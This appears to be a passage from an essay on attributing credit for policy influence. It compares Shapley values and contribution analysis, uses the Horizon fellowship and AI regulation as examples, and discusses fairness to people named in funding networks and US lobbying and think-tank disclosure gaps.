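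φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *n* is the number of parties, *P* is the set of parties that arrived before *i*, and *v* is what a set of parties would achieve without the others. The sum covers all *n*! orders. For the think tank (T) and the consumer group (C), *v* is 1 if the senator adopts the rule and 0 if not.

| Order | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| T, then C | T adds 0, C adds 1 | T adds 1, C adds 0 |
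| C, then T | T adds 1, C adds 0 | T adds 0, C adds 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| "Without them" test | 1 each | 0 each |

Each group gets half the credit in both cases, which is a sensible split but doesn't show whether both groups were needed or either would have been enough. Including the senator as a third party shows the difference. If the rule needs the senator and both groups, each of the three gets a third. If it needs the senator and either one of the groups, the senator gets two-thirds and each group gets a sixth.

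The choice of parties therefore affects the answer, and groups can exploit this. If both groups are needed and the think tank splits into a research arm and a lobbying arm, both necessary, the three bodies get a third of the credit each. The think tank's combined share rises from a half to two-thirds without anyone doing more work. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, points out this incentive to split and that the method ignores effort. Someone who makes one indispensable phone call gets as much credit as someone who spends a year drafting the rule.

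The larger problem is that *v* is mostly unobservable. Four parties can form 16 combinations, including the empty one, and we can observe the outcome of only one. Calculating a Shapley value for a real law therefore means applying an exact formula to mostly guessed values.

Its defenders and critics also disagree about whether anyone should use it to make decisions. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a $1,000 project worth 10. If both try to maximise the difference they make, each prefers 15 to 10, so they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. If each counted only a Shapley share of 7.5 from the joint project, they would choose the separate projects. But if Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice should pay for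 the rest, because this adds 15 units and her alternative adds only 10.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in arguing that if two people save two lives by acting together, each should count both lives, provided each would have acted regardless of the other. This is right for someone whose partners' choices are fixed. Dividing the credit into shares is more useful when funders are still coordinating, or when somebody wants to add up their past claims without double counting.

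Blame raises the same problem. If two companies each lobbied hard enough to defeat a safety rule on their own, neither would be to blame under the "without them" test. Parfit held that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, a view that *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines. A critic of industry can use that view to hold both companies responsible, but then has to accept the same reasoning when two AI safety groups claim credit for one law.

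### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of aid and advocacy programmes often avoid percentages altogether. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis, which asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme helped to bring about a result. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, Mayne's guide from 2008, sets out six steps:

1. Decide what question about cause and effect to answer, and how much confidence the answer needs.
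2. Write a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work should lead to the result, with the assumptions and risks at each step.
3. Gather the existing evidence, including evidence on other influences.
4. Assemble the account and find its weak links.
5. Look for new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the account, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

Mayne's definition of a cause also covers overdetermination. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, he counted a programme as a contributory cause if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result. The think tank's request and a receptive senator form one such package, and the consumer group's request and the same senator form another. Each group's request is necessary to its own package, even if the rule would have survived without that request. The investigator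 still has to find out which request influenced the senator, who may never have opened one of the letters.

An evaluation of two forestry research centres in the Congo Basin used this method to identify where their research had mattered, without assigning anyone a percentage of the credit for a regulation. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national forest management standards and the certification criteria for timber companies. Their theory of change recognised that international NGOs had also been active.

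Contribution analysis won't satisfy a funder who wants to know how much policy each dollar bought. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) advises against using it for questions about return on investment, and BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* also rules out using it to measure how much of an outcome a programme caused. The method can also be too lenient, because almost any group that worked on a subject can plausibly claim to have contributed. Mayne's guide partly guards against this by having evaluators first consider whether an important contribution is likely, given the programme's size and everything else affecting the outcome. BetterEvaluation recommends combining the method with an explicit test of causes, such as process tracing, which is probably the better safeguard.

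### What Founders Pledge's figures measure

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on where to donate, recommends the fellowship programme in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The evidence it gives is typical of what funders use to justify grants to policy groups.

| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government | The size of the problem |
| More than 50 fellows placed | Placements |
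| A 100% placement rate | Placements |
| 100% of those who finished stayed in policy or public service | Careers |
| The fellows interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service | Careers, as reported by the fellows |
| Changes to a law, rule or budget | No figure given |

None of the figures measures changes in policy. The placement figures are good evidence that Horizon does what it promises. The figure for staying in policy is weaker evidence of Horizon's effect, because people who apply for a policy fellowship usually already want a policy career. Founders Pledge acknowledges that it is too early to judge confidently how the fellowships affect careers.

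Mayne would call this a "minimalist" analysis, which combines a theory of change with proof that the programme delivered its outputs. Mayne gives vaccination as an example where that can be enough, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccinated people become immune. No comparable research shows that an office with an AI fellow writes better law, so 50 placements can't be counted as a policy result.

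Founders Pledge is more careful than many critics of the programme, since it doesn't credit Horizon with any law. It argues that expertise helps to prevent both too much and too little regulation, and that more money would allow more placements without necessarily displacing other donors. A fair test of that argument would assess the quality of the offices' work, for example by checking whether independent experts found fewer technical errors in their bills after fellows arrived. Opponents who treat the same 50 placements as proof of capture go further beyond the evidence, because they infer control over decisions from a count of jobs.

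The value of a placement also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. A fellow in such an office probably adds expertise rather than replacing a specialist. But if Horizon had several equally good candidates, the one it placed made little difference. In Sempere's calculation for a job with three equally qualified applicants, the organisation offering the job gets 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. Much of the credit for a fellow's work may therefore belong to whoever created the position, whether Horizon, its donors or the host office.

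### A form for reporting influence

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency drafts a rule in February that requires AI developers to keep safety test records for one year. A fellow joins the agency in March. In April a consumer group writes to the agency to ask for five years, and in May the fellow sends the team leader a memo proposing the same. The June draft and the final rule in October both require five years. The fellowship's main donor announces that its fellow "secured" the rule.

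| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fellow's memo helped to lengthen the period from one year to five |
| Outcome | The wording of one clause in the October rule |
| Chain | (1) The fellow proposed five years. (2) The team leader read the memo. (3) The memo persuaded the team leader. (4) The head of the agency kept the change. |
| Evidence for each link | (1) The memo, dated 12 May. (2) The team leader's e-mail of 14 May, which asks about a figure in it. (3) The June draft, which repeats the memo's argument that accident inquiries can take four years. (4) The final rule, although nothing records the head's reasons. |
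| Rivals tested | The consumer group's letter gives a different reason for five years, but may also have helped. A similar federal rule requires three years, so it is an unlikely source. The available files contain no sign that the team leader had already chosen five years, but they are incomplete. |
| Confidence | About 70% for the claim; close to zero that the fellow originated the rule, which the agency had drafted before the fellow arrived |
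| What would change the verdict | A note from before 12 May choosing five years would reduce the 70% to about 10%. A message in which the team leader credits the memo would raise it above 90%. |

Nearly all the doubt is about the third link. The 70% is the probability that the memo contributed. The probability that the period would have stayed at one year without the memo is lower, because the consumer group's letter might have been enough to change it.

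Both the donor and a critic of the fellowship could fairly say that a fellow the donor funded had probably helped to strengthen one clause of a rule already in progress.

Before publishing the form, the investigator should send it to the fellow, the agency, the consumer group and the donor. The fellow might reply that the team leader had decided on five years at a meeting and then asked for a memo to justify it. If the calendar confirmed that meeting, the fellow would have carried out the decision rather than caused it.

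### Fairness to the people named

In September 2026, as federal officials were attacking effective altruism by name, news outlets published new accounts of its network. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported that critics described a "coordinated" campaign. Readers have good reason to want to know about the funding, but a shared funder is not evidence that anyone gave instructions. Evidence of that would be something like a message, a condition in a grant agreement or a draft with the funder's edits.

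A group's traits are equally poor evidence about its individual members. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that opponents use some members' views on open borders and gender to discredit the movement. A junior aide named on a map may hold none of those views, and may have left the movement years ago or never joined it.

An investigator who names people should

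- describe the tie exactly ("received a fellowship that X funded", not "linked to X");
- give the tie's dates and the date of the last check;
- put the specific claim to the person before publication, allow reasonable time for an answer, and print the answer beside the claim;
- correct every published version of the map when a tie turns out to be wrong.

An employer may forbid staff to talk to reporters, so silence isn't an admission. An official's denial isn't conclusive either, because some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders, according to the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*.

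Funding should still be disclosed, because people who help to write laws exercise public power, and voters can't judge a possible conflict of interest if they don't know who pays the salary. The case for publishing names is strongest for funders, heads of organisations and officials who make decisions. For a junior fellow, readers usually need to know only the office, the funder and the subject of the work, unless the fellow's conduct is at issue.

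### Disclosure rules for lobbyists, think tanks and fellows

American disclosure rules depend more on a person's formal role than on how much influence they might have.

| | Who pays | What they work on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | Quarterly public reports name the client and give fees or spending | The same reports list issues, and the chambers or agencies contacted | People who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying need not register |
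| Think tanks | Public tax filings give total donations, but most can withhold donors' names | No general duty to list private briefings | Research, testimony and answers to officials' requests for information mostly fall outside the lobbying law |
| Fellows | A Senate supervisor must tell the ethics committee who pays an outside-funded fellow, and how much | No public record of a fellow's assignments | The payer may be a nonprofit with donors of its own |

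A think tank that sends officials a draft at their request may leave no lobbying record, while a lobbyist who sends the same text has to report the client. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose related funding from the federal government and foreign governments, but not from private foundations.

Horizon's funding shows how the gaps combine. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, the two largest grants listed for 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money to a sponsoring charity and later recommend where it should go. The filings name the sponsor but not the donor, and they list the larger grant's purpose only as "health". A reader can trace a fellow's salary to Horizon and then to the sponsors, but can't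 identify the original donor from public records unless the donor or Horizon discloses more.

Host offices could close much of this gap without a new law by publishing each outside-funded fellow's dates of service and subjects, along with the organization paying the fellow and its main donors. They could also pay for the expertise themselves. Representative Nathaniel Moran plans to add an AI specialist to his personal staff in the next Congress, and if his office pays the salary from its own budget, there will be no outside funder to disclose.
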